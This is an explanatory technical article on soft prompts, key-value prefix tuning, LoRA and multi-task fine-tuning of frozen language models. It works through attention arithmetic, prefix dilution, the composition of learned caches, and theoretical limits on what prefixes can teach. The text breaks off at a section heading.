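# Soft Prompts and Key-Value Prefixes on Frozen Models: Transfer to Unseen Tasks, Compared with Multi-Task Fine-Tuning

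## What are soft prompts, key-value prefixes and multi-task fine-tuning?

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training sets the network's weights, which number from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions. People usually adapt such a model further to make it good at a particular task, such as summarising news articles. The established method is to continue training the weights on examples of the task. Another method, which became popular in 2021, keeps all the weights fixed (a frozen model) and learns a small set of vectors that the model processes before the real input. Researchers call these vectors a soft prompt if they enter only at the model's input, and a key-value prefix if they enter at every layer. Multi-task fine-tuning changes the weights, but trains a single set of them on many tasks at once. With either approach, one can ask how much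 training on some tasks helps with others.

### Attention and the key-value cache

Nearly all current language models are versions of the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The length of this vector, d, is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of L layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The worked examples below use L = 24 and d = 1,024, the dimensions of GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-large, two older models with roughly 350 million weights each.

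In the attention step, three weight matrices convert each token's current vector into three new ones. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) gives the intuition: the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for the content it passes on. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query q with every available key k, which yields one score per key. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, so that they do not grow too large, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

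output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√dₖ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√dₖ)

The larger the weight a token gives to another, the more it "attends to" that token. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel on shorter queries, keys and values, then joins the results. Models that generate text also apply a mask, so that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to whatever is at the start of the sequence.

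Because of the mask, later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model that writes one token at a time can store them instead of recomputing them. This store is called the key-value cache. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the model's working memory because it determines which information later tokens can reach. In each of the example model's 24 layers, every token adds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, for a total of 49,152 numbers per token.

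### Methods that change the weights

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's weights on examples of a task. This produces a complete new model for each task, so a user with ten tasks has to store ten models.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that storage. The method, described in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), keeps each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The inner dimension they share, called the rank r, can be very small. At rank 8, the correction to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues correct only the query and value matrices. In the example model that means 48 matrices and 786,432 numbers, which agrees with the 0.8 million they list for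 RoBERTa-large, compared with 355 million for full fine-tuning. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred LoRA-adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned ones.

### Methods that add vectors

A frozen model can take on new tasks through its input. In in-context learning, the user places a description or a few worked examples of the task before the question, without any training. Li and Liang, whose method is described below, built on this idea. Putting the word "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" far more likely to come next, so they reasoned that some context might make a model perform a whole task. But in their preliminary experiments, GPT-2 and BART, another model of that generation, failed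 to summarise a table when given plain written instructions.

Prompt tuning searches for such a context among vectors instead of words. A written prompt consists of the embeddings of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, replace these with m vectors that may take any value, and stack them on top of the embedded input. The frozen model then processes the combined sequence as if all of it came from text. The soft prompt is the only thing to train and store, and it has m·d numbers. With m = 20 and d = 1,024 that makes 20,480. (Lester and colleagues also give the figure 20,480, but for a different case: 5 vectors in an 11-billion-weight model whose embeddings are 4,096 wide.)

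*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds m extra keys and m extra values at every layer, in front of those the layer computes from the text. The prefix needs no queries because the model doesn't use the outputs at its positions. The real tokens attend to the prefix as well as to the text, which changes the weighted sum in each layer. A prefix is thus a segment of key-value cache that isn't computed from text, so it contains 2·L·m·d numbers, where the factor 2 counts keys and values. For m = 20 in the example model, this gives 2 × 24 × 20 × 1,024 = 983,040, or about 0.3% of a model with 355 million weights. For the original experiments on GPT-2 Medium, the formula gives 245,760 numbers for a prefix of length 5 and 491,520 for length 10, close to the 250,000 and 500,000 that Li and Liang report.

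Other papers count and define prefix parameters differently. Hu and colleagues use L·m·d, without the factor 2, because their version learns one vector per position and layer, and the frozen matrices compute both key and value from it. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) likewise defines the prefix as vectors that pass through the frozen key and value matrices, so key and value are not independent. The survey by Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, describes one prefix that all layers share, whereas the matrix in Li and Liang's paper has separate entries for each layer. Newer model designs reduce the parameter count further. In grouped-query attention, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, several query heads share one set of keys and values. A model with a quarter as many key-value heads as query heads would need a prefix a quarter as large.

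P-Tuning v2 is a later form of prefix tuning for tasks in which the model labels text rather than writes it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, say that the idea is not new. They keep the learned vectors in every layer and change the details around them. The most important change is a classification head, a small output layer of a few thousand numbers. It starts from random values and is trained together with the prefix, so the user has to store it too. The best prefix length is fewer than 20 positions for simple classification and around 100 for tasks that need a label on every token, such as finding names in a text. Liu and colleagues call this whole family of methods "prompt tuning", which often causes confusion. Here the term covers only methods that learn vectors at the input.

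Gupta and colleagues show how closely the methods are related. Worked examples and soft prompts both fill part of the cache with keys and values that the frozen model computes, from real text in the first case and from learned embeddings in the second. Prefix tuning learns the keys and values directly, so a prefix can hold combinations that no input could produce. This ordering, from least to most flexible, holds for models that process text strictly from left to right. Lester and colleagues used T5, whose encoder lets every position attend to every other, so a soft prompt's keys and values change with the input that follows, unlike those of a fixed prefix.

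### Training a prefix

The data are pairs of an input x and a desired output y, for instance an article and its summary. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Place the current prefix in front of the input and run the frozen model.
2. Compute the loss, −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prefix, x, y₍before t₎). It is small when the model gives high probability to each correct output token in turn.
3. Work backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to find how a slight change in each number of the prefix would change the loss.
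4. Move the prefix a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and leave all the weights alone.

The third step also uses the frozen weights, because the prefix affects the output through them. The method therefore needs access to the inside of the model, and its savings are limited. According to Lialin and colleagues, the common optimiser Adam needs three extra bytes of memory for every byte of trainable weights, one for the gradient and two for its running averages. Frozen weights need none of these. But the backward pass still has to run through the network, and their comparison lists no saving there for either prompt tuning or prefix tuning. In Li and Liang's table-to-text experiments, one pass over 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with a prefix and about 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning.

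Soft prompts are trained in the same loop. In *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, Lester and Constant (2022) found that an unusually large learning rate of 0.3 was important for good results.

Prefixes proved harder to train directly. Li and Liang found the results very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, and slightly worse overall. They instead train a smaller matrix with 512 numbers per position, together with a feed-forward network that expands each row to the full 49,152. This network is much bigger than the prefix it produces, since even a single linear map between those two sizes would have some 25 million weights. After training, the user runs the network once more, saves the resulting prefix and discards the network. Liu and colleagues saw a consistent gain from this method on some datasets, including RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows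 from another. On others, such as the yes/no questions of BoolQ, it made almost no difference or did harm.

A prefix's starting values matter most when training data are scarce. Li and Liang got better results when they started from the keys and values of real words than from random numbers. Words related to the task worked best, but even an unrelated word like "elephant" worked better than random numbers. Gupta and colleagues can start from the key-value cache of worked examples, so that training improves on in-context learning.

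### One set of weights for many tasks

In multi-task fine-tuning, the developer trains one shared set of weights on a mixture of data from several tasks. Lester and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, a T5 model trained jointly on the language-understanding tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, with the task's name written before each input. The developer stores one full copy of the model, however many tasks there are. Because every update affects all tasks, training on one can make the model worse at another, which is known as interference or negative transfer. Developers try to prevent this by task balancing, which means choosing how often each task appears, how much its errors count, or how to correct conflicting gradients.

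Instruction tuning is multi-task fine-tuning in which the input describes each task in words ("Translate this sentence into French") instead of naming it with a fixed label. A user can then describe a task that was not in the training mixture, which gives the model some information about what to do. FLAN and T0 were early examples, and both drew on soft-prompt research. Lester and Constant report that FLAN's prompt-tuning experiments ran on their code and that T0 began from model checkpoints they had released.

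| Method | What training changes | What the user stores | Size in the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | a full model per task | 355 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | low-rank corrections to chosen matrices | the corrections, per task | 786,432 |
| Prompt tuning, m = 20 | vectors at the input | the soft prompt, per task | 20,480 |
| Prefix tuning, m = 20 | keys and values in every layer | the prefix, per task | 983,040 |
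| P-Tuning v2, m = 20 | as prefix tuning, plus an output layer | prefix and output layer, per task | 983,040 plus a few thousand |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | all weights, on all tasks together | one full model for all tasks | 355 million in total |
| Instruction tuning | all weights, with tasks stated in words | one full model for all tasks | 355 million in total |

How many tasks to train on and what to train are separate decisions. Liu and colleagues, for example, also train one set of prefix vectors jointly on several datasets, with a separate output layer for each dataset. Besides storage, the choice of what to train affects how requests can be batched. Since a prefix is just additional cache, a server can answer requests for different tasks in a single batch, using the same model with a different prefix for each task. This is awkward with LoRA once the corrections are part of the weights.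 Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, still list mixed batches among the main difficulties of weight-based methods.

### What "transfer to unseen tasks" can mean

*Source tasks* are the tasks whose data was used to train the prompt, prefix or weights. The *target task* is the one on which researchers measure the benefit. It is held out, or unseen, if it was not a source task. Papers use the phrase "transfer to unseen tasks" for at least three experiments, and good results in one do not imply good results in the others.

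In **zero-shot use**, the researcher applies the model, soft prompt or prefix trained on the source tasks without training on any examples of the target task. For an instruction-tuned model, the researcher writes an instruction for the new task. For soft prompts or prefixes, the researcher attaches vectors from the source tasks unchanged or assembles new ones from a stored collection. This is the most demanding test because all the information about the target task has to come from the source tasks, the frozen model and the wording of the input.

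In one form of transfer, vectors or weights learned on source tasks serve as **a better starting point** for training on the target task. A prompt can help in this way even if it is useless on the new task without further training. The proper comparison is the same training from an ordinary start, and the benefit is a higher final score or a need for fewer examples and training steps. P-Tuning v2 uses joint training for this purpose, to supply initial values for the prefixes of the individual tasks. Much of the research on soft prompts studies this form of transfer, and *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) makes transfer learning one of the two main branches of its classification.

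**Fixed text representations.** The researcher runs texts from the target task through the adapted model, saves one vector for each text and trains a small classifier on these vectors, keeping everything else fixed. The classifier learns from the correct labels, so the model itself does not have to produce an answer. A high score means that the vectors contain the relevant information in a form the classifier can use, but it is not evidence that the model could do the task by itself. P-Tuning v2 also puts a small classifier on top of the model, but it trains the prefix on the target task too, so its ordinary results do not test this kind of transfer.

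All three differ from a change of domain, in which the task stays the same and only the subject matter is new. Li and Liang's "unseen" results test a change of domain. In one experiment, they train a prefix to turn facts about nine categories of subject into sentences, then test it on five other categories. In another, they train a prefix to summarise news and test it on sports reports. Lester and colleagues train a soft prompt on questions about Wikipedia passages and test it on questions about textbooks and biomedical articles. They call this "zero-shot domain transfer", so "zero-shot" can describe a change of domain as well as a change of task. Their hardest experiment to classify uses two datasets that the GLUE benchmark counts as separate tasks. The first task is to judge whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates, and the second is to judge whether two sentences from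 the news are paraphrases. The second is formally a held-out task, but a prompt that has captured how to judge whether two texts mean the same thing would already suit it.

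## How does a prefix change what a frozen model computes?

A prefix affects a frozen model only through attention. In each head, the prefix adds its keys and values to those of the text, and the head's output is a weighted average over both. The weights must still sum to one, so any weight on the prefix reduces the total weight on the text.

### One attention head

Take a single token and a single head. Let sⱼ be the score between this token's query and the key of content token j (the dot product, already divided by √dₖ), and let vⱼ be that token's value. "Content" means the real tokens, as opposed to the prefix. Without a prefix the head's output is

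o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / C, where C = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A prefix adds m keys, with scores rᵢ, and m values uᵢ. Let P = Σᵢ exp(rᵢ). The softmax now divides everything by C + P:

new output = (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ + Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)uᵢ) / (C + P)

The first sum equals C·o. With α = P/(C + P) for the prefix share, C/(C + P) is 1 − α, and so

new output = (1 − α)·o + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/(C + P)

The weights aᵢ sum to α. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this form to show how closely a prefix resembles an adapter, a small trainable module inserted into a frozen layer. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) reached it again while studying the limits of the method. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* also uses this form and starts from a correct equation, but its printed formula for aᵢ leaves C out of the denominator. With that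 formula, the weights would always sum to one and the text would have no influence.

Suppose a head attends to two content tokens with scores 0 and ln 3. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Adding a single prefix key with a score of ln 4 raises the sum of the exponentials from 4 to 8, so the content weights fall to 0.125 and 0.375, and α = 0.5. If the content values are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the head's original output is (1, 3). With a prefix value of (5, 1), the new output is 0.5·(1, 3) + 0.5·(5, 1) = (3, 2).

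The second content token still gets three times as much attention as the first. This holds for any prefix, because the ratio of two content weights is exp(sⱼ − sₖ), which contains no prefix term. Within a layer, a prefix can reduce the attention on the text as a whole, but it cannot change how that attention is divided among the content tokens. Petrov and colleagues confirmed this on the first layer of LLaMA, where the relative attention over the text stayed the same after they added a prefix.

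Prefixes differ from LoRA in two further ways. A LoRA correction starts at exactly zero, but a prefix has no equivalent starting point. Even a prefix value of zero would halve the output in the example. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that no prefix leaves a head unchanged on every input, since α is always above zero, although in practice a key with very low scores makes α negligible. The paper also shows why a user can merge LoRA, but not a prefix, into the weights. When the input is a single token, an ordinary head gives it a weight of one, so the output is a linear function of the token's vector plus a constant. With a prefix, the weight varies with the token, and for almost every prefix, no choice of the head's own matrices can reproduce that.

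### What the keys do and what the values do

The prefix keys determine how much attention each token gives to the prefix, and the values determine what the token receives from it. In the example, a second token might have the same content scores but a score of 0 against the prefix key. The prefix then gets 1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 0.2 of this token's attention, and the token's output is 0.8·(1, 3) + 0.2·(5, 1) = (1.8, 2.6). This output also moves towards (5, 1), but less far than the first token's.

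With more than one prefix vector, the keys can also direct different tokens' attention to different values. Gupta and colleagues construct a case that depends on this alone. Every content token's vector is a multiple of one fixed direction, positive for class 1 and negative for class 2, so the content values all lie on one line, and so does any reweighting of them. The head must output one new direction for class 1 and another for class 2, both at right angles to that line. Two prefix vectors are enough to do this. Their values are the two target directions, and their keys point in opposite directions along the line of the queries, so a class 1 token scores high on the first key and low on the second, and a class 2 token does the reverse. With scores of 5 and −5, and content exponentials that total 4 as before, 97% of the attention goes to the right value. Increasing the keys' magnitude brings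 the output arbitrarily close to the target.

The construction drives α towards one, which erases what the head computed before. It proves what a head can do with a prefix, but a useful prefix in a real model would have to preserve more of the text's contribution to the head's output.

The number of prefix vectors, m, limits how varied the addition can be. For every token, the sum Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ combines the same m values, so it lies in a space of at most m dimensions. He et al. compare m to the width of an adapter's narrow middle layer. The limit applies to each head separately. GPT-2 Medium has 16 heads of 64 dimensions, so 64 prefix vectors can span everything one head can output.

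Trained prefixes do not seem to use this capacity. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the vectors of a longer prefix in nearly the same way for every input. The prefix then adds more or less of one fixed mixture, much as a single vector would. They suspect this happens because the frozen matrices in their version compute each key and its value from the same learned vector, so changing the vector to attract attention also changes what the prefix adds. Li and Liang's prefixes have separate keys and values, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

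A bug can produce an extreme form of the same result. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) describes a prefix whose vectors are produced by a projection initialized at zero. The vectors start out identical and receive identical updates, so they were still identical after 600 training steps. Adding copies of a key still has an effect, because m keys with score r draw as much attention as one key with score r + ln m. Going from 2 vectors to 32 raised the measured prefix share from 0.191 to 0.296, but accuracy stayed at about 0.64. A larger prefix share therefore does not by itself show that the prefix is more useful to the model.

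### Length and dilution

If all attention scores are equal, the prefix share is m/(m + n) for m prefix vectors and n content tokens. Twenty prefix vectors receive 20% of the attention beside 80 tokens, and 0.5% beside 3,980. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) calls the same loss of influence "prefix decay" when the prefix is ordinary text.

Training can push the scores of prefix keys above those of the text, so equal scores are only a baseline. To keep 20% of the attention beside 3,980 tokens, the 20 prefix keys need exponentials about 50 times as large as those of an average token. This takes a score only 3.9 higher, because ln 50 ≈ 3.9. If the advantage is fixed, however, the prefix's share of attention, α, still shrinks as the text grows. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the average prefix exponential is at most c times the average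 content exponential, then α is at most cm/(cm + n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n once the text is long. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) proves a related bound for prompts made of text: when all scores lie between −B and B, no single key can receive more than e²ᴮ/n of the attention among n keys. With B = 3, the factor e²ᴮ is about 400, so the bound restricts attention only when there are more than about 400 keys. At 4,000 keys, it limits any single key to about 10% of the attention.

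Yang and colleagues measured the total attention on the prefix while GPT-2 Medium wrote texts of up to 512 tokens, using written prefixes to control sentiment and learned ones to control topic. Attention to both kinds of prefix fell as the text grew, and a curve of the form c/(t + b), where t is the number of tokens generated, fitted the decline well. Topic control also weakened. With Air-Decoding, a method that compares the model's predictions under different prefixes, 88% of the first halves of 512-token texts were on topic, but only 75% of the second halves were.

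Control could also fade because a long text may drift for reasons unrelated to attention, so Yang and colleagues changed the prefix's share of attention directly. At every step they added β·ln(l/m) to each prefix score, where l is the total length, m is the prefix length and β sets the strength. If all scores are equal, β = 1 keeps the prefix share at about one half however long the text becomes. They used β = 0.5 for GPT-2 Medium, which under the same assumption raises a 0.5% share to about 6.6% at a length of 4,000. Topic accuracy over whole texts of 512 tokens rose from 81.2% to 84.1% with no retraining. The gain is modest, but it shows that dilution is part of the cause. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, also rose, from 22.7 to 32.5.

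*PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the weak results of prefix tuning on recent models to this trade-off. When α is small, the prefix has little effect, and when α is large, the text has less effect. As evidence for the second half, the paper compares the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a prefix, on a similarity scale where 1 means that the two sets have the same geometry. The similarity was 0.880 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. A longer prefix therefore changes the vectors more, but these figures do not separate harmful changes from the ones that training was meant to produce.

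### Several prefixes joined end to end

A prefix is a piece of key-value cache, so nothing prevents a user from joining several. The derivation is the same, with one P for each prefix. The share of prefix k becomes Pₖ/(C + P₁ + P₂ + …), and every prefix added to the row lowers the shares of all the others as well as the text's. With equal scores, prefixes of 20 vectors each and an input of 80 tokens, the shares are:

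| Prefixes joined | Share of each | Share of all prefixes together | Share left for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 7.1% | 71.4% | 28.6% |

A prefix trained alone has only operated with the share of attention in the first row. When it is combined with nine other prefixes, it contributes about a third as much, and the text it is meant to act on also loses most of its attention weight.

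The largest test so far uses cartridges, which are learned caches that each stand in for a long document. According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the original work on cartridges reported that separately trained ones could be loaded and queried together, but demonstrated this only for pairs. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) loaded all 20 cartridges for a set of patient records at once. Accuracy on questions with five answer options fell to 26.0%, where guessing gives 20%. Accuracy rose when each cartridge was trained with others present in some of the examples. Training with ten at a time gave 56.4%, and the best mixture reported gave 77.8%, whatever order the cartridges came in.

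The number of cartridges sharing attention cannot fully explain the difference, because it is the same in the good and bad cases. The attention scores differ. A cartridge trained alone is never trained on questions about someone else's records, so its keys don't learn to score low on them. When other cartridges are present during training, keys that attract attention at the wrong moment raise the loss. *Cartridges at Scale* gives a similar explanation, that the model had never learned to tell the separately trained caches apart.

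### From one layer to the next

The ratios stay fixed only in a layer whose input is unchanged, which in practice means the first layer. The prefix changes that layer's attention output, which feeds into each token's vector. The next layer applies its frozen matrices to these changed vectors, so its queries, keys and values change too.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let tᵢ be the first layer's original output for token i, αᵢ its prefix share, and μ the value of a single prefix vector, so that the new output is αᵢμ + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ. Let H be the frozen matrix that combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Leaving out the constant scaling, the second layer's score between tokens i and j is now

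αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The last term is the original score, scaled down. To see what the others do, suppose every token has the same prefix share α. Each of the first two terms is then the same for all j, so the softmax cancels them. This leaves (1 − α)² times the original score plus α(1 − α)μᵀHtⱼ, an added term that depends only on the token receiving attention.

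At α = 0.5 both factors are 0.25. Content scores of 0 and ln 3 shrink to 0 and 0.27, so weights of 0.25 and 0.75 flatten to 0.43 and 0.57 without any bonus. If μᵀHtⱼ is larger for the first token by more than ln 3, the first token receives more attention than the second. A prefix in one layer can therefore reverse which of two tokens receives more attention in the next layer, which a prefix in that next layer cannot do. It still cannot change H, which determines how particular pairs of tokens match, and this limits the tasks a prefix can teach.

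Real models also add each layer's input back to its output, rescale the vectors and pass them through feed-forward networks, so the formula shows how a prefix acts but not how large its effect is. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* provides some direct evidence from a deep model. It compares attention maps from the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat with and without a trained prefix, after removing the prefix positions and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. If the ratios had stayed fixed, the two maps would be identical. They differ visibly, though the paper compares only one example from each of two datasets. This does not contradict the finding of Petrov and colleagues, who looked at the first layer.

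A prefix affects the output only through the frozen layers, so the same method can work well or not at all depending on their weights. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained prefixes that made GPT-2 label words by part of speech with 94.3% accuracy. On a copy with randomly reset weights, the same method reached 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common label.

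### Three ways to fill the same cache

The formula for the shift in an attention head's output is the same whether the extra keys and values come from worked examples in text, a soft prompt or a learned prefix. These sources differ in which keys and values they can supply.

Soft prompts offer more choices than text, and learned prefixes offer more than soft prompts. Any text can be turned into a soft prompt by copying its embeddings, and any soft prompt into a prefix by running the model and saving the cache, but neither conversion can always be reversed. Petrov and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B from each of its 32,000 tokens and obtained 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting one learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without trying to find them all. With both text and soft prompts, a position's key and value in each layer come from the same internal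 vector. In the first layer of a left-to-right model, a soft prompt is exactly a one-layer prefix, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes, so a learned prefix gains its extra freedom in the later layers.

This freedom has a drawback when caches have to work together. A model has processed text throughout its training, so its queries already handle the kind of keys that text produces. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) computes the cache of a long written instruction in isolation, adjusts the keys for their new position and inserts them into another context. The next-token scores closely match those from processing everything afresh, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.999 across the models tested. This test differs from the one with 20 cartridges, so the figures are not comparable, but it does show that building a cache separately does not by itself stop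 it from working in another context.

### Where learned prefix values lie

Gupta and colleagues tested whether trained prefixes add directions that text does not supply. They examined the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B on test inputs from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with prefixes trained on worked mathematics problems. For each head, they collected the values computed from the text and found the smallest set of directions that accounts for 90% of their variance. Most heads needed fewer than half of the available dimensions. Gupta and colleagues report that typically 70–90% of the "energy" of the learned prefix values lay outside the subspace spanned by these directions.

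The 70–90% figure is less striking than it sounds, because energy normally means squared length and the paper's formula divides plain lengths. Squaring the figure gives 49–81%. A random vector would also score about as high. If the text's values occupy half of the dimensions, a random vector has on average half of its squared length outside them, which is 71% by the paper's measure. If they occupy 30%, the result is 84%. The measurement shows that trained prefix values are not confined to the directions the text mostly uses, but not that training favors the other directions.

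The rest of the model receives the weighted sum of these values, and two studies describe its effect differently. Gupta and colleagues find that the last layer's token vectors spread over about 20% more dimensions with a prefix than after LoRA or full fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* isolates the change that a prefix of 32 vectors makes to the last layer's attention output, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to label emotions, and finds it concentrated in a few directions. These findings can both be true. The studies use different models and tasks, and Gupta and colleagues measure the whole token vectors, while *PrefixMemory-Tuning* measures only the difference made by the prefix. If attention is divided in nearly the same way for every token, as Petrov and colleagues observed, even very diverse prefix values would blend into much the same addition for each token, but later layers could still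 spread the effects of that addition over many dimensions.

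## What can a prefix teach a model, and what requires changed weights?

Within one layer, a prefix cannot change how a token's attention divides among the tokens of the text. From this, Petrov and colleagues argue more broadly that a prefix can bring out a skill the model acquired in pretraining, or combine several such skills, but cannot teach a task that requires tokens to attend to each other in a new way. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the query and key matrices. If they are right, a prefix helps with an unseen task only when the frozen model already has the necessary skills.

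For a single layer, the fixed attention ratios are a theorem. For deep models, Petrov and colleagues rely mainly on experiments with small transformers.

### Sorting, adding and counting

The experiments use short sequences of digits. In the simplest one, a transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order, and Petrov and colleagues then tried to make it sort them into descending order. Another model learned four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so its output was right only about a quarter of the time. A much deeper model learned the same four tasks and then had to learn two new ones. One combines two of the original tasks, sorting up and then adding one. The other replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 2 6 2 becomes 2 1 2.

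| Frozen model | Pretraining | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | sorting up | sorting down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | all four tasks | each of the four | 90–98% | "high", no figure |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | all four tasks | sorting up, then adding one | 93% | not reported |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | all four tasks | counting | 1% | not reported |
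| 4 layers, 4 heads | all four tasks | counting | 0% | 92% (rank-1 LoRA) |

Attention maps explain why a prefix fails to teach the model to sort in descending order. The original model attends to the smallest digits first, and it still does so with a prefix. Full fine-tuning reverses this order.

The success on the four mixed tasks needs a different explanation, since a prefix that only shifts a layer's output in a fixed direction doesn't seem able to do much. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and writes them into different parts of each token's vector, and that the shift from the prefix then determines which one the feed-forward network selects. The layer's outputs fell into four separate clusters when each task had its own prefix, but bore no visible relation to the model's eventual answer when there was no prefix.

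A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve the counting task exactly, so the task is not hard in itself. In the four-layer model, Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix of 12 vectors with a LoRA correction that had the same number of trainable parameters. Only LoRA learned to count, so having too few parameters does not alone explain why the prefix failed.

This comparison is their best evidence that the two methods differ, but it doesn't fit their explanation neatly. The LoRA correction applied only to the feed-forward layers, so the query and key matrices stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix. The model could therefore learn to count without new attention matrices, because changing the tokens' vectors between one attention layer and the next changes the attention scores indirectly. A prefix also changes those vectors, but evidently not in a way that helped. The failure could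 also lie in the training, because a prefix that works may exist even though gradient descent didn't find it.

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, but they predict that no number of worked examples in the context will teach a large model to translate into a language it has never seen.

### When the prompt contains the answers

The same paper also proves that, in a specially built transformer with a vocabulary of V tokens, a single learned vector can specify any mapping from input tokens to output tokens. This at first seems to contradict the paper's main claim. There are V to the power V such mappings, and a real token in the same position could select at most V of them. The learned vector can specify them all because it has one entry per vocabulary token, and each entry encodes the output for that token, so the model only has to read off the right entry.

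Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, extend the idea to whole sequences. They construct one transformer that can approximate every function in a large class, given a suitable soft prompt for each. The functions must be Lipschitz, meaning a small change in the input can change the output only by a proportionate amount. In the proof, they round inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of mappings, and use the prompt to select one.

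The index gets long quickly as the number of input and output numbers grows. With one input number, one output number and ten grid values, there are 10¹⁰ possible mappings. Ten prompt entries with ten possible values each are enough to index them, and these entries could be the outputs for the ten possible inputs. With ten input numbers and ten output numbers, the grid has 10¹⁰ possible inputs and each needs ten output values, so a full list of answers has 10¹¹ entries.

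Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, show that a far simpler transformer is enough. According to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), their result needs only one attention head to approximate any continuous function, and the depth required for sequences grows in proportion to their length. The result depends on the frozen weights being suitable, and nothing guarantees that training on text produces such weights. In an extreme counterexample from their earlier paper, a feed-forward layer in their simplified transformer has a weight matrix of zeros, so all information about the input is lost there and no prefix can restore it.

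More recently, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved a version that needs no pretraining at all. A single attention layer with random weights can approximate any Hölder function (a smoothness condition similar to Lipschitz) on a bounded, smooth region of the input space. The construction imitates a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a function's value at x by averaging its known values at sample points xᵢ. Closer points count for more, with weights proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²), where h sets how quickly the influence fades. Multiplying out the square gives

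−|x − xᵢ|²/2h² = x·xᵢ/h² − |xᵢ|²/2h² − |x|²/2h²

The last term is the same for every sample point, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are a dot product with x plus a constant for each sample point, a form that attention scores can take. Each prompt vector can therefore store one sample point in its key and the function's output at that point in its value. This construction needs a long prompt, a wide layer or prompt vectors of very large magnitude, and Hsu and Lai show how these requirements trade off against each other.

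These theorems rule out any proof that prompts are powerless in every transformer, but we can conclude much less from them about learning. In each construction, the prompt holds the function's values, and Petrov and colleagues remark that someone who already had a table of all the answers wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

### A dataset that no prompt can fit

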